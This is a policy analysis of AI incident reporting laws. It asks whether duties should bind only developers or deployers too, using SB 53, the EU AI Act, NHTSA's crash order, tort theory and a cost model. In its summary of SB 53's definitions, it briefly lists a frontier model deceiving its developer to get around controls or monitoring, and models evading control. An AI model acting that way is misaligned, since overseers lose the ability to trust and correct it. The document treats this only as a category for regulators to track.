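# Developer-only versus deployer-inclusive coverage in AI incident reporting laws

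## Who builds, who deploys and what a reporting duty contains

An AI incident reporting law requires somebody to tell an authority when an AI system has caused harm or, under some laws, has come close to causing it. Governments have had similar rules for aircraft, medicines and medical devices for decades, but rules for AI are recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, July 2025) counted only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, that had adopted mandates for general-purpose systems. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own. These laws differ over who has to report. The three state laws bind only the companies that develop the most powerful models, while the EU's rules for high-risk systems also bind organisations that use AI in their work. A US federal order on automated vehicles binds both the companies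 that make the vehicles and those that run them.

The choice matters because one organization rarely knows everything about an incident. Suppose a large company trains a language model and sells access to it. A firm with ten employees uses the model to build a product that turns doctors' notes into discharge letters, and a hospital licenses the product. One patient's letter gives twice the prescribed dose of a blood thinner. The patient follows it and comes back four days later with internal bleeding.

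The model company has model logs, which record the input, the output, the time and the customer's account. Its filters look for misuse, so they are unlikely to flag a discharge letter with a wrong but plausible dose. The ten-person firm has product logs, which may show which hospital sent the notes, which version of the software produced the draft and whether a doctor edited it before signing. If the firm also keeps the notes, it has the right dose in the notes and the wrong one in the draft, but nobody there has a reason to compare them. The hospital has the prescription and the letter, and it has the patient in its care. The patient has the letter and knows the symptoms, but probably doesn't know that software drafted the letter.

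In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find that signs of incidents are spread over partner companies, cloud providers, downstream developers and applications, and conclude that no single actor can see them all. Many companies monitor their systems, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that they could still miss the downstream effects of agents, which are AI systems that act on a person's behalf. Neither finding measures how often developers miss a harm. The nearest figure comes from a study of generative AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Monitoring should work comparatively well in a cloud service because the company that monitors it also runs it, but that company doesn't have the same view of what happens in a hospital ward.

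Injured people don't usually go to the developer. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. The poll covered consumer products in general, but a patient harmed by a hospital's AI system would presumably also go to the hospital first.

### Roles and their names in law

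A developer is an organisation that trains an AI model or builds an AI system. In the example, the model company trains a model and the ten-person firm builds a system around it, so both are developers. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services, here the hospital. A user is the person who operates the system, here the doctor who requests the draft and signs it. The patient is none of these, although with a consumer chatbot the user and the injured person are often the same. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, separates the roles similarly, with different fields for alleged developers, alleged deployers and the parties harmed or nearly harmed (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*).

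Legislators use different terms for developers and deployers. The EU AI Act's nearest word for a developer is "provider". The European Commission's online edition of *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A firm can therefore become a provider without writing any code, by commissioning a system and selling it under its own brand. A firm that integrates a model into a system, as the ten-person firm does, is a "downstream provider". A "deployer" is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity, so somebody at home who asks a chatbot about a rash is not a deployer. Yesiltuna's (2026) comparison of versions shows that an earlier text of the Act said "user" instead of "deployer",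 so in older commentary on the duties of "users", the word may well refer to organisations such as hospitals and banks.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, defines "manufacturer" and "operator" in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). A manufacturer develops, makes, assembles or imports vehicles or their equipment, which includes driving software. An operator is the entity that runs a vehicle with an automated driving system on a public road, which makes it the counterpart of a deployer. Private motorists have no duty under the order, as the agency confirms in its notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The EU Act uses "operator" more broadly than the US order, to cover providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers and distributors.

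The word "deploy" can also mislead in SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful models. It means "to make a frontier model available to a third party", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws. The company that releases the model is therefore the one deploying it, rather than the hospital.

| Role | In the example | EU AI Act | NHTSA's order | SB 53 |
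|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a model | Model company | Provider | Manufacturer | Frontier developer, if the model is large enough |
| Developer of a system | Ten-person firm | Provider or downstream provider | Manufacturer | No defined term |
| Deployer | Hospital | Deployer | Operator | No defined term |
| User | Doctor | No defined term | No defined term | No defined term |

One company can hold two of these roles. NHTSA's definitions expressly allow this, and a robotaxi company that writes its own driving software and runs its own fleet is both manufacturer and operator. In the EU, "putting into service" includes supply for a firm's own use, so a hospital that built its own letter-writing tool would be both provider and deployer. AI companies also use their own models internally, and SB 53 requires incident reports to state whether the incident was associated with such use. A law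 that binds only developers therefore still covers their own deployments.

### The parts of a reporting duty

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) lists what the designers of a reporting system must specify: which events are reported, what information is reported about them, who reports, when and to whom, and what penalties and protections apply. The list also applies to voluntary schemes. For a legal duty, it helps to separate out one more element, what a company must know before the duty begins, because the laws differ widely on it.

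The duty-holder is the person or company that the law requires to report. The law may also allow others to report. Under SB 53, for instance, members of the public can submit reports through the same state office as developers, but only developers are required to.

The trigger that brings the duty into force consists of an event and a state of knowledge about it. Small choices in how a law words the event can greatly narrow the duty. Wei and Heim recount a 2023 study by Kesari of US state data breach laws, some of which exempted breaches of encrypted data. Companies in those states did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

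Laws can differ in how much a company must know before the reporting period begins. Under SB 53, it begins when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, the law's term for its narrow set of reportable events. Under NHTSA's looser standard, it begins when a company has "notice" of a crash, which includes media reports, customer complaints and lawsuits, even if the company has not verified the facts. A company therefore cannot delay a report to NHTSA by declining to look into a newspaper story.

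The deadline runs from when the company learns of the event, so a shorter deadline does not make the company learn of it sooner. SB 53 allows 15 days in the ordinary case, NHTSA allows five days for the more serious crashes, and the EU's data-protection regulation allows 72 hours for a breach of personal data.

Incident reports may go to a regulator, another public body or, for some deployers, the system's developer. The choice affects how candid people are. The US aviation regulator lets pilots and other staff send voluntary safety reports to NASA, which cannot punish airlines. Wei and Heim attribute part of the scheme's success (more than two million reports since 1975) to this arrangement.

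The last element of a reporting duty is the penalty for violating it. NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, and its penalty clause names only large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also report. Wei and Heim note that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine deters people from volunteering what they know. Heavier fines therefore do not necessarily lead to more reports.

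### Detecting, explaining and reporting

People debating who should report often conflate three activities: detection (learning that an incident has happened), diagnosis (working out why) and reporting (sending what one knows to the recipient named in the law). Different organisations may be best placed to carry out each one.

Detecting an AI incident is harder than noticing an injury, because someone also has to connect the injury with an AI system. The hospital in the example will notice the bleeding, but its staff may blame the wrong dose on a tired doctor and file it as a medication error. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, notes that users may not know that a product runs on a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build applications). Being close to the harm is less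 useful when a deployer does not know what is inside the product.

Diagnosing the error requires other evidence. The model may have misread the notes, the product may have cut off a line before passing them on, or the doctor may have typed the wrong figure. To choose between these explanations, an investigator needs the original notes, the instructions the product added, the model's output and the record of edits. The hospital is unlikely to hold all of these. Sidhu and colleagues treat preserving such context as a separate task, and point out that deployers may not be able to monitor some of it adequately, such as the material users supply to a model. A firm may also have deleted its logs by the time a hospital contacts it.

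An organisation can report an incident before it knows the cause. Wei and Heim see merit in a phased mandate for severe incidents, under which an organisation reports shortly after discovery and amends the report as it investigates. NHTSA already requires a company that lacks some of the information on the due date to file what it has and update it later. Under the European Commission's draft template for serious incidents, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, organisations give a likely cause at the outset and the root cause in a final report.

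This weakens a common argument for leaving deployers out, that they cannot explain how a model failed. Gailmard and colleagues would require core AI developers to report, on the ground that they have the most technical insight into failure modes, and would let integrators and end-users report voluntarily. Technical insight is a good reason to make developers investigate, but it gives them no way of hearing about the patient. However, people who cannot diagnose a failure may send reports of little use. Sidhu and colleagues expect open-ended questions without enough guidance to produce uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows, and an authority with few staff cannot investigate every report.

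### What to ask of a reporting law

Anyone comparing these laws needs to know what each covers, what it costs the firms it binds, and whether those firms are likely to notice incidents.

Coverage here means the share of incidents within a law's intended scope that somebody has a legal duty to report. (Wei and Heim use the word differently, for the range of people from whom a system solicits reports.) It is hard to measure because nobody has a full count of unreported incidents. Aviation comes closest to having one. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the regulator's database. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of all reports and added detail to another 7%. The 91% figure measures actual reporting, whereas coverage describes only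 legal duty, so a law with wide coverage may still yield few reports if companies ignore it or never learn what happened.

Official figures on the cost of reporting are rare, but NHTSA estimates that its crash-reporting order takes the companies concerned a combined 19,208 hours a year, about the working time of ten people. That figure is a poor guide to the burden on a small firm, which has to read the law, take advice and set up a procedure whether it has one incident or none. Bommasani and colleagues argue that reporting is cheap because a company bears the cost only when an adverse event occurs. Yet they also say that companies must be equipped to monitor for the events they are to report, and monitoring is an ongoing expense. Lawmakers often respond with a size threshold. US workplace-safety rules excuse businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs, and the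 same exemption would free the firm in the example. Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless advise against generic thresholds based on company size in AI, because a small company can build a very influential model.

A reporting duty that begins with discovery has no effect on a company that discovers nothing. The model company in the example could comply fully with such a duty and never send a report about the bleeding patient. Adding duty-holders who are closer to the harm should help, though they may also miss incidents. In an emergency-room study that Wei and Heim cite, healthcare providers' reports most often identified new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers also helped to identify them. Differences in who notices incidents underlie the argument for placing the duty on the least-cost detector, the party that can learn of an incident at the lowest cost. That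 party may be neither the best able to prevent the incident nor the best able to explain it.

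## The argument for placing the duty on whoever can detect incidents most cheaply

The argument adapts an idea from tort law, the branch of law that decides who pays for accidents. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, which he called the "cheapest cost avoider". Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls the book the most important on tort theory of the previous fifty years.

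Calabresi wanted to replace a rule based on fault. Under a formula that the judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is negligent for not taking a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. For a $100,000 injury with a 1% chance of happening, any adequate precaution costing less than $1,000 is worth taking. A court that uses the formula has to work out these figures. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish version of a *Yale Law Journal* article, proposed giving the court the easier task of deciding only which party was "in the best position to make the cost-benefit analysis" and to act on the result. That party would pay for accidents whether or not it had been careless, so it would have a reason to prevent the ones worth preventing.

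*Guido Calabresi on Torts*, by Pardolesi and Tassone, describes how a court in Venice used similar reasoning in 2003. A girl was badly hurt when she fell against a glass wall in her school's gym, and the school began using unbreakable glass only afterwards. The judge held the education authorities liable, partly because they were in the best position to control the risk and pay for precautions. The girl could have protected herself only by giving up the class.

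Under this argument, the duty to report should fall on whoever can detect an incident most cheaply, rather than whoever can avoid it most cheaply, because someone has to recognize an incident before anyone can report it. In the Venice case, the girl was hurt in front of her teacher, so nobody had to work out that an accident had happened. Her parents sued, and the court only had to decide who should pay. But in the discharge-letter example, the hospital could treat the bleeding without ever learning that software had contributed to it.

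### From avoiding accidents to detecting them

Lawyers already apply Calabresi's principle to AI, though mostly to preventing harm. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) consider a system that produces plausible but false medical information that somebody relies on. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform carrying the information could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Curl and Rozenshtein expect reasonable people to disagree about which of these was cheapest. As a starting point, they suggest looking to developers and deployers for unpredictable failures and to users for deliberate misuse.

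The party that can prevent an incident most cheaply may not be the one that can detect it most cheaply. In the discharge-letter example, the ten-person firm may well be the cheapest preventer, since it could add a check that compares every dose in the draft with the doses in the doctor's notes. But if a bad letter goes out without that check, the hospital is better placed to find out, because the patient comes back to it. A law that gave the reporting duty to the cheapest preventer would then give it to a firm that never hears about the patient's bleeding.

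One part of Curl and Rozenshtein's analysis does apply to detection. They argue that deployers and users know more about how people use an AI system, and so are often better placed to deal with harms that depend on context. A wrong dose is such a harm, because ten milligrams of a drug may be right for one patient and dangerous for another, and the sentence in the letter would read the same for both.

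Developers are the first to see other incidents. A hospital would have no way of knowing that someone had stolen a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data may hear of a collision before anyone else who could report it. Who can detect incidents most cheaply therefore depends on which events a law covers. If it covers only thefts of weights and failures inside the laboratory, there is little reason to require hospitals to report.

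Calabresi and Hirschoff also allowed for cases where the party best able to weigh the costs is not the best able to act, and there they would have the court compare the parties' advantages. The same difficulty arises with patients in incident reporting. They notice their symptoms first, but the hospital has a much better chance of connecting those symptoms with an AI system.

The idea also has an administrative advantage, which applies to reporting as well as to accident law. Calabresi's test was meant to save courts from deciding, accident by accident, whether somebody should have taken more care. A legislature can likewise name in advance a class of parties that must report, so nobody has to argue after each incident about who should have noticed it. A rule this simple will include some parties that are poor at detecting incidents.

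Tort law divides a single loss, so any part that falls on one party doesn't fall on the other. A reporting duty can bind several parties at once, which weakens the analogy. Legislators therefore don't have to find the one party that can detect incidents most cheaply. They can ask whether adding another group of duty-holders brings in enough new reports to justify the expense.

Companies also have a weaker incentive to detect and report incidents than to prevent accidents they must pay for. A company that detects and reports an incident bears the cost of doing so, while much of the benefit goes to other companies' customers. It may therefore have little reason to look for incidents, even if it can detect them cheaply.

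### A simple model of adding deployers

The gain from adding deployers depends on how many incidents they notice that developers miss. Suppose that H reportable incidents happen in a year, and that developers detect each one with probability p and deployers with probability q, independently of each other. If everyone reports what they detect, a developer-only law yields Hp reports. Developers miss H(1 − p) incidents, and deployers notice a share q of those, so extending the duty to deployers yields H(1 − p)q extra reports.

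In an invented example, there are 200 incidents a year, of which developers detect 25% and deployers 60%. Developers report 50 incidents and miss 150, and deployers detect 90 of those 150. If each extra report avoids $500,000 of harm elsewhere, the 90 reports are worth $45 million a year. But if there are 20,000 deployers and each spends $3,000 a year on reading the law, training someone and keeping a procedure in place, compliance costs them $60 million. Extending the duty to deployers therefore raises the number of reported incidents from 50 to 140 but loses $15 million a year.

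The loss comes from firms that have nothing to report. Even if each of the 200 incidents in a year happened at a different deployer, 99% of the 20,000 deployers would pay for a procedure they did not use that year.

Now suppose the law binds only the 2,000 largest deployers and that 70% of incidents happen there. They supply 63 of the 90 extra reports, which are worth $31.5 million and cost $6 million, a gain of $25.5 million. The 18,000 smaller deployers would have supplied the other 27 reports at a cost of $54 million. That is $2 million per report, compared with about $95,000 for the large deployers.

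Calabresi and Hirschoff made a similar calculation for precautions. If a $100 safety device prevents ten equal accidents, avoiding each one costs $10. A reporting procedure also costs less per incident when a firm sees more incidents. In the invented example, the large deployers detect incidents more cheaply only because they see more of them, and a nurse in a small clinic may spot a wrong dose just as quickly as one in a large hospital. Actual laws tend to set their thresholds by revenue, headcount or computing power, which are only rough guides to how many incidents a firm will see.

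A threshold also leaves out some incidents, in this case 27 a year. Legislators could instead try to make reporting cheaper for small firms. The 27 reports are worth $13.5 million, so a duty on the smaller deployers would pay for itself if it cost each of them less than $750 a year. A short form and a telephone line might cost less than that, but a compliance programme would not.

The least certain number is the value of a report, which depends mainly on what the authority does next. A report could be worth far more than $500,000 if it leads a vendor to correct a fault in several hundred hospitals, or nothing if nobody reads it. With the other figures unchanged, placing the duty on large deployers is worth the cost if a report is worth more than about $95,000. Extending it to small deployers is worth the additional cost only if a report is worth more than $2 million.

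Independence is a convenient assumption but probably wrong. If r is the share of all incidents that both developers and deployers would detect, the number of extra reports is H(q − r). Under independence, r equals pq, which is 15% here. The table also covers the extremes of no overlap, where developers and deployers never detect the same incident, and complete overlap, where deployers detect everything developers do and more. The overlap is assumed to be the same at large and small deployers.

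| Overlap | Share both detect | Extra reports, all deployers | Value, against a cost of $60m | Extra reports, 2,000 largest | Value, against a cost of $6m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 120 | $60m | 84 | $42m |
| Independent | 15% | 90 | $45m | 63 | $31.5m |
| Complete | 25% | 70 | $35m | 49 | $24.5m |

Requiring every deployer to report breaks even at best, while requiring only the largest to report yields a net benefit in all three cases. That benefit is less certain if deployers are poor at detecting incidents. If they notice only 20% of incidents, independently of what developers detect, the largest 2,000 would still add 21 reports worth $10.5 million, at a cost of $6 million. But if developers already knew about everything those deployers noticed, the deployers would add no reports and the $6 million would be wasted.

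A hospital and its AI developer should often detect the same outages, because an outage stops the hospital's work and sets off the developer's alarms. They should less often both detect a wrong dose, which a doctor may catch but a misuse filter won't. Covering deployers therefore adds more to a law aimed at errors like wrong doses.

The calculation leaves out the authority's costs. If all deployers had to report and detections were independent, the authority would receive reports from both the developer and the deployer for 30 incidents a year, and would have to match them. The duplicates may still be useful, because the hospital's report would contain the prescription and the developer's could contain the logs.

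### Evidence on who notices

The real values of p and q are unknown. The closest thing to a measurement comes from the study of cloud services already mentioned, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). It used Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024 to compare hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services with incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. The generative AI services included Azure OpenAI, through which customers use OpenAI's models. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in the generative AI services, compared with only 13.7% in the other services.

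The 38.3% includes incidents reported by Microsoft's own engineers as well as by its customers, and the published figures do not separate the two, so it can't be read as the share that deployers detect. The records also contain only incidents that somebody noticed, so they can't show how many went undetected.

The gap between generative AI services and other services may partly close with time. Of the generative AI services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other purposes. Microsoft had about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 generative AI incidents that monitors caught, compared with 74 in its other services. Better monitoring since early 2024 may well have reduced the share of incidents detected by people.

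Some failures are hard for this kind of monitor to detect. One monitor that Chen and colleagues describe raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour, but it would count a call that returns a well-written letter with the wrong dose as successful. The researchers call such cases "invalid inference", meaning that the service returns a bad answer without reporting an error, and they report that users often find them. Among the severe incidents they studied in detail, 14.5% were of this type, including failures of the filters meant to block harmful content. The rest were slow services and failed deployments, which would rarely count as reportable harms under an AI incident law. The argument for including deployers therefore depends more on the 14.5% than on the headline figure.

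At Microsoft, 6.6% of the generative AI incidents that people reported were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of those from monitors. This is some evidence against the objection, which critics of wider duties might raise, that reports from people are unreliable. However, people more often sent incidents to the wrong team. Microsoft reassigned 14.3% of the incidents they reported, compared with about 9% of those from monitors, and incidents reported by people took longer to resolve.

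Chen and colleagues list faulty hardware, wrong settings, code defects and customer misuse as possible causes of the same bad output. For example, a worn-out processor can make a model produce gibberish, which a customer can see immediately without having any way to inspect the processor.

In many recorded incidents, there is no separate deployer for a law to bind. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka examined 962 cases in the AI Incident Database and found that the same organisation had developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of them. Adding deployers to a law would bring in nobody new in these cases, provided that the law already covered the organisation as a developer. In another 9.4%, neither the developer nor the deployer was known. Four-fifths of those cases involved deepfakes, and a reporting duty is of little use against anonymous fraudsters.

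That leaves about 46% of cases in which a deployer might add something, including some where only one of the two parties is known. These percentages describe news coverage rather than AI incidents in general, because the database relies on media reports, almost all in English, and journalists prefer surprising stories about well-known companies. Many of the cases with a single developer and deployer are Tesla crashes or failures on social media. Ordinary errors in hospitals and offices, where the developer and deployer are usually different, are probably underrepresented. The database fields also don't record who noticed the problem.

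Some incidents are hard for anyone to detect. In one case in the database, a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. A doctor can't tell from one missed case that the error rate is too high. Someone has to compare hundreds of predictions with patients' outcomes. The hospital has the data to do this, but it will find the problem only if it chooses to check.

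Sidhu and colleagues also warn that neither providers nor deployers may be able to detect some harms that are spread thinly over many people. Only reports from the people affected would reveal these harms. In the invented example, neither developers nor deployers detect 60 of the 200 incidents, so even a duty on every company would leave 30% unreported.

### When a duty to report discourages looking

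The most serious objection to placing the duty on the least-cost detector is probably wilful blindness, the legal term for deliberate ignorance. A company that must report whatever it discovers can avoid reporting by discovering less, and a company that can detect incidents cheaply can usually also stop looking for them at little cost.

The economic theory of self-reporting doesn't remove the problem. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) showed that letting offenders report themselves has two advantages: the authority saves the cost of finding them, and they face a certain penalty instead of a gamble. Suppose a factory has spilled chemicals and faces a one-in-ten chance of a $100,000 fine. Its expected fine is $10,000, so a certain fine of slightly less would persuade it to confess, with little loss of deterrence. The theory concerns people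 who report their own behaviour, and the factory can do so because it knows about the spill, but a hospital doesn't know that its letters contain wrong doses until somebody checks them.

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, identified the corresponding problem in corporate crime. A firm that searches for crimes by its own staff raises the chance that the authorities will learn of them and punish the firm, so a heavier penalty may lead it to search less. Hamdani and Klement similarly find that harsh penalties on a whole professional firm might discourage monitoring within it.

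The best-developed reply is to reward firms for looking for incidents. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, favour high penalties that are reduced for firms that monitor, investigate and report. The reduced penalty is still substantial, because it equals the harm divided by the probability of detection. If a harm of $100,000 had a one in four chance of coming to light, a cooperative firm would pay $400,000 and an uncooperative one would pay more. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had given companies some form of legal privilege for their environmental audits, but Arlen and Kraakman concluded that such privileges, which only protect firms' internal findings, did not give firms adequate reasons to monitor, investigate and report.

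They wrote mainly about deliberate wrongdoing by employees, although they argue that the basic structure also suits accidents for which a firm is liable without fault. Most AI incidents are accidents, and the deployer may not be liable for them at all. The general lesson still seems sound: a law should leave a company worse off if it avoids looking for problems than if it looks and finds them.

A reporting law can do this by changing what triggers the duty. NHTSA's notice standard is one example. A stricter law could cover incidents that a company should have known about, or require specific checks, such as comparing a sample of discharge letters with the doctors' notes every few months. Curl and Rozenshtein's discussion of enforcement gives this approach some support. They suggest that investment in monitoring and detection may be worth more than higher penalties, because the certainty of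 punishment deters people far more than its severity.

Required checks would raise costs for every firm the law covers. In the invented example, the extra reports from the largest deployers would be worth the money as long as each deployer spent no more than $15,750 a year, about five times the original figure. Covering small deployers was already too expensive at $3,000.

In the model, the duty on the 2,000 largest deployers costs $6 million, so it needs only 12 extra reports to break even. It would produce that many even if those deployers' detection rate fell from 60% to about 12%. But this calculation overstates the case for the law, because a hospital that stopped checking its letters would also stop correcting them, and the harm to its patients could easily exceed the value of the reports.

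Wilful blindness is a problem for developers as well. A developer bound by SB 53 could discover fewer incidents by keeping its logs for a shorter time. The objection therefore applies to any duty that depends on actual knowledge and is no particular reason to exclude deployers.

Deployers also differ in how much they want to know about incidents. A hospital has to find out why a patient is bleeding in order to treat her. An employer that uses AI to reject job applicants has no similar need, and it never learns whether they were suitable because they go elsewhere. Required checks are therefore more important for the employer than for the hospital.

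### Whether contracts could do the work

Another objection is that companies can share information without being legally required to. A developer that wants to hear about failures can write a notification clause into its licence or offer a discount to customers who send useful reports. If the developer must report what it learns, the authority will learn of the incident even if the deployer has no duty to report it.

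Calabresi and Hirschoff discuss when such bargains succeed. In their example, one party can prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the other can do so for $50, but the liability rule leads the second party to act, so the precaution costs $45 more than necessary. The second party could pay the first to take the $5 precaution instead, but only if bargaining were free.

Bargaining over AI incidents usually faces obstacles. The hospital in the discharge-letter example has a contract with the ten-person firm but none with the model company, so news of the bleeding would have to reach the model company through the firm. The firm might prefer not to pass it on, since it could lose a customer or face a claim. A model company that must report every incident it discovers also has less reason to ask for notifications. Even a perfect bargain would reflect only the interests of the parties to it, not those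 of other hospitals that use the product and would benefit from a warning.

Contracts reduce what a law can add. If the largest deployers' contracts already brought half of the 63 extra incidents to the developers, a legal duty would add about 31 reports worth $15.75 million, well above its cost of $6 million. The duty would cost more than the reports it added were worth if contracts brought in more than about 81% of the extra incidents. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell how close real contracts come to that share.

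A law can also work through contracts by requiring developers to give their customers a way to report incidents. A button inside the letter-writing product would spare each hospital from setting up its own procedure, and could attach the draft and the software version automatically. Calabresi saw a similar advantage in making manufacturers pay for accidents, because they could spread the cost through their prices. A developer could spread the cost of the button over all its customers, including clinics too small to justify a $3,000 procedure.

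## Developer-only reporting in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 was the first of the three state laws that bind only developers, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws reuse most of its wording and take effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which would have had a state board oversee safety rules for the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He then convened the working group that produced the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which recommended an approach of "trust but verify". State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and SB 53 seeks to put the group's recommendations into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls the new bill much narrower than the old one and "very light-touch".

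### Who has to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need almost four months to do that many. The total includes the original training, fine-tuning and other later changes, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to improve an existing model.

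A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. The ten-person firm in the discharge-letter example would not become one by building a product on somebody else's model. Its status would be slightly less certain if it also fine-tuned that model, because the computing power used for later changes is added to that used for the original training. But the definition also depends on how much computing power the developer itself has used, and the firm would have used very little.

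A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Every frontier developer must report incidents, whatever its revenue.

In California, incident reports must come from "any frontier model developer", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection correctly stated, but lawyers and journalists often describe the duty as one for large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's client note *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) assigns it to large frontier developers and lists only three of the four kinds of incident. Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, also describes a duty on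 large developers. The mistake is understandable, since the bill's official subject line refers to "large developers" and most of its heavier duties apply only to them.

### Which incidents count

The term "critical safety incident" covers four kinds of event. The last column of the table is an inference from the definitions rather than part of the law.

| Event | Harm needed before it counts | Who would probably learn of it first |
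|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authority | Death or bodily injury | The developer for the theft, but somebody else for the injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | The victims and the emergency services |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Whoever was using the model |
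| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk | The developer |

An incident is catastrophic only if it is large enough and the model was doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, assault, extortion or theft. If discharge letters with the wrong dose injured 200 patients, the incident would not count, because the model that wrote them was doing none of these things. The act doesn't define "loss of control", but the phrase doesn't naturally describe a model that wrote the letter its user wanted and made a mistake in it.

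In the discharge-letter example, SB 53 would not require anyone to report the bleeding patient, even if the model company heard about her the same day. Extending the duty to hospitals would not change this unless the legislature also widened the definition of a reportable incident. SB 53 should be judged mainly on the events it was meant to cover, and the case for adding deployers depends on whether they would notice some of those events sooner.

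According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments made to meet opponents' concerns narrowed the definition by limiting some kinds of incident to those that result in harm. A developer therefore does not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody gets hurt. The thief could still use the model to cause serious harm later, but by then the developer may be unable to connect that harm to the stolen copy.

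SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, and from lawful activity by the federal government. It excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, too, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This last exclusion limits the catastrophic incident category and, indirectly, the one for deception, but not the categories for injuries from a loss of control or stolen weights.

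This exclusion is reasonable in principle, but it is hard for a developer to apply. Suppose a small firm builds an agent on a frontier model to manage a power company's network, and the agent shuts the network down and causes $2 billion of damage. If the fault lay entirely in the firm's own code, a report from the model's developer would reveal little about the model. But the evidence of where the fault lay is in the firm's logs and the power company's records, and the developer has only its own logs. Elsewhere, an organisation can report an incident before diagnosing it, but here the developer needs at least a partial diagnosis to know whether it has a duty to report.

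### Deadlines, contents and confidentiality

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law is unclear on whether the developer must also report such an incident to Cal OES within the 15 days.

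The act doesn't define discovery either. A developer that confirms an incident through its own investigation has plainly discovered it, but it is less clear whether a developer has discovered an incident when a customer's complaint about it sits unread at the support desk for a month.

The report can be very short. It must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of the incident, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The act doesn't require the developer to name the deployer, count the people affected, suggest a cause or describe a remedy. These are minimum contents, so Cal OES could design a form with more questions, but the reporting section gives it no express power to demand more information later. A developer that learns more "may" amend its report, whereas NHTSA requires companies to update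 theirs.

California exempts reports from its public records law because, according to the legislature, they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

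Confidentiality probably makes developers more candid, but the act contains no procedure for warning other deployers of the same model. If an agent built on a frontier model injured someone in one factory, a second factory using the same agent would learn of it only if the developer or an agency chose to share the information.

### Penalties and the smaller developers

A large frontier developer that fails to report an incident can face a penalty of up to $1 million, which the Attorney General has to seek in court. A smaller developer that conceals a critical safety incident also breaks the law but does not face this penalty.

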